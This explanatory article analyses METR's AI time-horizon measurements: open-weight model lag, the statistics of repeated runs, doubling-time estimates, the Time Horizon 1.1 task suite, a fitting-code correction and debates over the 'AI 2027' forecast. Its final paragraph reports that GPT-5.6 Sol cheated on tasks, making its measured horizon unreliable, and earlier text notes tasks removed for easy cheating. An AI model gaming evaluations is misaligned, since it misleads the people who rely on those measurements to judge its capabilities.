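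Token budgets are a less likely explanation. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, four times R1's budget, but its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

### Running a cheaper model twice

In 2026 a forum user argued that Chinese models could match the closed frontier if people simply ran them twice, and that this would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

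1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

METR's curve gives R1-0528 about a 33% chance of completing a 92-minute task, the length at which o3 succeeds half the time. With two runs, the chance of at least one success would rise to 1 − 0.67², or 55%. The user found that two runs were enough for most of the model pairs compared, with Kimi against Claude Opus 4.5 as the main exception.

The formula fails because the 33% is an average that includes tasks the model never solves, however many times it tries. For example, on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, one run solves half of all the tasks. The formula predicts that two runs would solve 75%, but they would solve only 58%, and no number of runs could solve more than 67%.

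After another user objected to the assumption of independence, the author looked at METR's results for individual tasks and conceded that the method was flawed. Kimi almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still solved some of them. The author still thought, correctly, that repeated runs help on tasks a model can sometimes do.

Running a model more than once helps only if someone can tell which run succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can check automatically, but much other work has no such test. Users of the closed model can also run it twice. Price is a stronger argument for open-weight models. In March 2025 METR found that they cost 5 to 28 times less than closed models of similar ability from seven months earlier.

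### The lag in 2026

METR (2026) re-measured only 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged task suite, and none of the open-weight models in the table was among them. More recent estimates of the lag have to come from other groups, which use different tests.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The same month, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Most of METR's tasks are private, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to how these models would do on them.

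For cybersecurity, one of METR's main subjects, Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 465* (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. METR's figure of 7 to 8 months for R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi falls within the earlier range. More recently, in October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

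## Did the new measurements change the estimated doubling time?

The 2025 measurements hardly changed METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time, which was about seven months in March 2025 and is now a little over six. But they strengthened the evidence that growth sped up around 2024. Among models released since 2023, the best time horizons have doubled about every four months.

Kwa and colleagues estimate the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's 50% time horizon h against its release date and fitting a straight line:

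log₂ h = a + d / D

Here d is the release date in days, a is a constant and D is the doubling time. In the current version of METR's paper, D is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% time horizon gives almost the same result, 204 days. But o3 was already well above the line, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. METR therefore mentioned a possible shorter doubling time of about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, points out that this suggestion was based on only six models.

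### Only record-setters count

METR fits its trend only to frontier models, those with a longer time horizon than any earlier model. Of the 33 models measured on the original task suite, 17 qualify. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese models all scored below the existing record, so they could not affect the trend.

In the figures METR listed for the original suite in January 2026, the rule selects seven models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes), o3 (94), Grok 4 (109), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), GPT-5 (138), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289). Opus 4.1 is borderline because its first published score was five minutes below Grok 4's, which would have excluded it. Including it makes almost no difference to the trend, because GPT-5 came out two days later with a longer horizon.

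Under this rule, a slowdown affects the estimate only when a new model sets the next record. If no company had beaten o3 for a year, the fitted line would not have changed, because there would have been no new point to pull it down.

### One data set, several doubling times

METR's comments on the trend seem inconsistent. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR said that AI capabilities may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. In November, it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. In January 2026, it described growth over 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

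Most of the disagreement comes from using different starting dates. These are the doubling times, in days, that METR published in January 2026 for the original suite (Time Horizon 1.0) and the enlarged one (1.1). The growth rates are calculated from them.

| Models included | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
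| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 10 times | 17 times |

A line fitted to the whole period has to pass near GPT-2, a 2019 model with a two-second horizon, so faster growth in the last two years changes the line's slope only a little. The 2025 models can therefore fit the long-run trend fairly well and still be part of a much faster recent trend.

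The figures since 2024 come from fewer models over a shorter time, and METR gives no interval for them. Some outside evidence does support a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024 and Epoch's own index by 90% in April 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the trend's starting date. In early 2026, a METR staff member calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, given Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend implied a record time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of 131 days would give about 40 hours, and one of 89 days would give more than 110.

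### How much one model can change

It is tempting to skip the fitted line and compare two models directly. If the horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ over a given number of days, the implied doubling time is

D = days × ln 2 / ln(h₂ / h₁)

The results for 2025 are all over the place:

| From | To | Days between releases | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 68 | 50 |
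| o3 | Grok 4 | 84 | about 390 | – |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 204 | 137 |
| o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 217 | 247 | – |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 | 158 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 | 188 |

A dash means METR's January update had no new score for one of the models. The 390-day figure for Grok 4 is especially uncertain. With the scores METR first published, 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, it drops to about 326 days. Grok 4 scored below o3 in about a quarter of METR's resamples, which would mean no growth.

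The estimated doubling time is 247 days when measured from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 137 days when measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, even though the two later models came out only five days apart. METR published the Opus 4.5 score a month after the Codex-Max score, so for that month the slower estimate was the latest one. A commenter under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* recalls that "AI 2027" lead author Daniel Kokotajlo took the Codex-Max result as a likely return to the seven-month doubling trend.

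*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, argues that METR's measurements are too noisy for short-run trends. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The argument goes slightly too far, because METR may still be able to tell two models apart when their intervals overlap, if both faced much the same tasks. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. But comparing models removes only the errors they share, so over a few months, a model that happens to be good at the subjects of a few long tasks can still double or halve the apparent pace.

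### Talk of a slowdown

Many readers drew conclusions from each new score anyway. When METR published a time horizon of 80 minutes for Opus 4, one forum commenter called it minor good news and thought it fit the slower trend from before reasoning models. After Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39 minutes, another found it comforting that horizons weren't growing as fast as people had feared. A third took Sonnet 4.5's score as a first sign that exponential growth was levelling off.

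These models were weak evidence about the frontier. Companies often release models that don't beat the record, and a smaller or cheaper model may not have been meant to. Opus 4 was Anthropic's largest model at the time, so its failure to pass o3 was some evidence about Anthropic's progress, but OpenAI and xAI passed o3 within four months.

GPT-5 was a better test because it set a record. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The rise from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 gives the same figure. The post added that o3 might have been a one-time jump and that progress since then had been close to the historical rate. In the table above, the doubling time on the original suite was 68 days up to o3 and 204 days from o3 to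 GPT-5, which fits this reading.

The post's author had thought 8-hour horizons by August were plausible. When horizons fell short of that, the author cut the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The post forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, growth from GPT-5's later score of 214 minutes on the new suite would reach nearly 10 hours by April 2026. METR's best estimate for that month's record-holder was 17.4 hours, with an interval starting at 8.5 hours, so the forecast looks too slow, but the measurement doesn't quite rule it out.

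The case for a slowdown was stronger at 80% success. The best 80% time horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3 to 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of roughly 11 months, and Opus 4.5 then scored 27 minutes. A reader of *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the 80% horizon had stayed nearly flat while the 50% horizon jumped. Part of the apparent slowdown came from the measurement, since METR's data now show an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

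### The "AI 2027" curve

GPT-5 also set off an argument about "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its authors, at the AI Futures Project, had published a graph with a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes 15% less, as on their graph, and the first takes D, then all the doublings together take

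D (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = D / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 D

With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon would become infinite after about 27 months. An ordinary exponential never does.

The graph showed the 80% time horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, which a forum reader called strong evidence against the model behind the curve. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of their forecasting model and apologized for that. The author accepted that people could reasonably judge them on the curve, but argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central path to automated coding by March 2027. The authors also explained that the curve represented the scenario, not their median forecast, which was later.

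AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* later concluded that time horizons were keeping pace with a central trajectory at the scenario's speed, but growing more slowly than the "erroneously graphed" one. The reader was right about the published curve, which was more than seven times too high by the end of the year. The group's defense of the full model is reasonable but hard to test, because the model produces many trajectories and the group chose the comparison after the published curve had gone wrong. In its March 2025 analysis, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. One more year of noisy scores is weak evidence about whether later doublings will be shorter.

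### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, raising the total from 170 to 228. The removed and edited tasks mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

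The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end had been 4.4 times the estimate and was now 2.3 times. These are some of the changes in the 50% time horizon, in minutes:

| Model | 1.0 | 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
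| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because time-horizon estimates went down for early models and up for recent ones. The models themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them. The evaluation software had less effect. On the new tasks, o3's estimated time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

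On the original tasks, time horizons grew slowly between o3 and GPT-5 and quickly between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but the new suite reversed this pattern. The apparent slowdown in the summer of 2025 was therefore probably due to the choice of tasks rather than a change at the AI companies.

METR did not at first re-run Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added Codex-Max in February, and Opus 4.1 appears in its analysis from March. METR's reasons for skipping models included that some were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier. The second reason can't apply to Grok 4, which held the time-horizon record when it came out but has no point on the new trend.

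The all-time estimate stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't re-run any models from before 2023. It kept the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with the new ones.

METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 new long tasks. It estimated the rest, and found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the scores of the strongest models and makes growth look faster. A rough correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to under 8 but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so the problem mainly affects the latest points in the 2025 trend.

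### Two sets of corrections

Even the scores for the original suite changed after METR first published them. Sonnet 4's rose by ten minutes, while GPT-5's and Grok 4's changed by only one. METR lists the later figures without giving a reason. A change to the fitting method would probably have affected all the models, so METR more likely re-scored or repeated some runs of particular models. The trend barely changed, because the scores that moved most were not frontier points.

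The second correction did concern the fitting method. METR is supposed to choose the horizon and steepness β that make each model's observed successes and failures most likely. Until March 3, 2026, its code instead maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The β² term is a regularization penalty on steep curves, so it made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve that still matches the model's high success rates on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. Flattening shortens the 50% horizon of a weak model and the 80% horizon of nearly every model. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

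The fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and Opus 4.5's from 5.3 hours to 4.9. By itself, this should have lengthened the doubling time slightly.

### The current trend and the 16-hour limit

The new measurements didn't change the estimated doubling time, apparently because new records offset the correction. According to Poleg in *The Task Horizon*, METR's latest fit gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and about 129 days since 2023. Metavert, using METR's data as of October 2026, gives an interval of 104 to 158 days for the 129-day figure. METR says it has seen no evidence that the exponential growth is slowing.

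The newest record in the data is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17.4 hours with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added it in May, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In its progress report for December to February, METR had already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

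Cheating makes this worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. With the first figure, Sol would be below the record and left out of the trend, while either of the others would make it the highest point by far. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.
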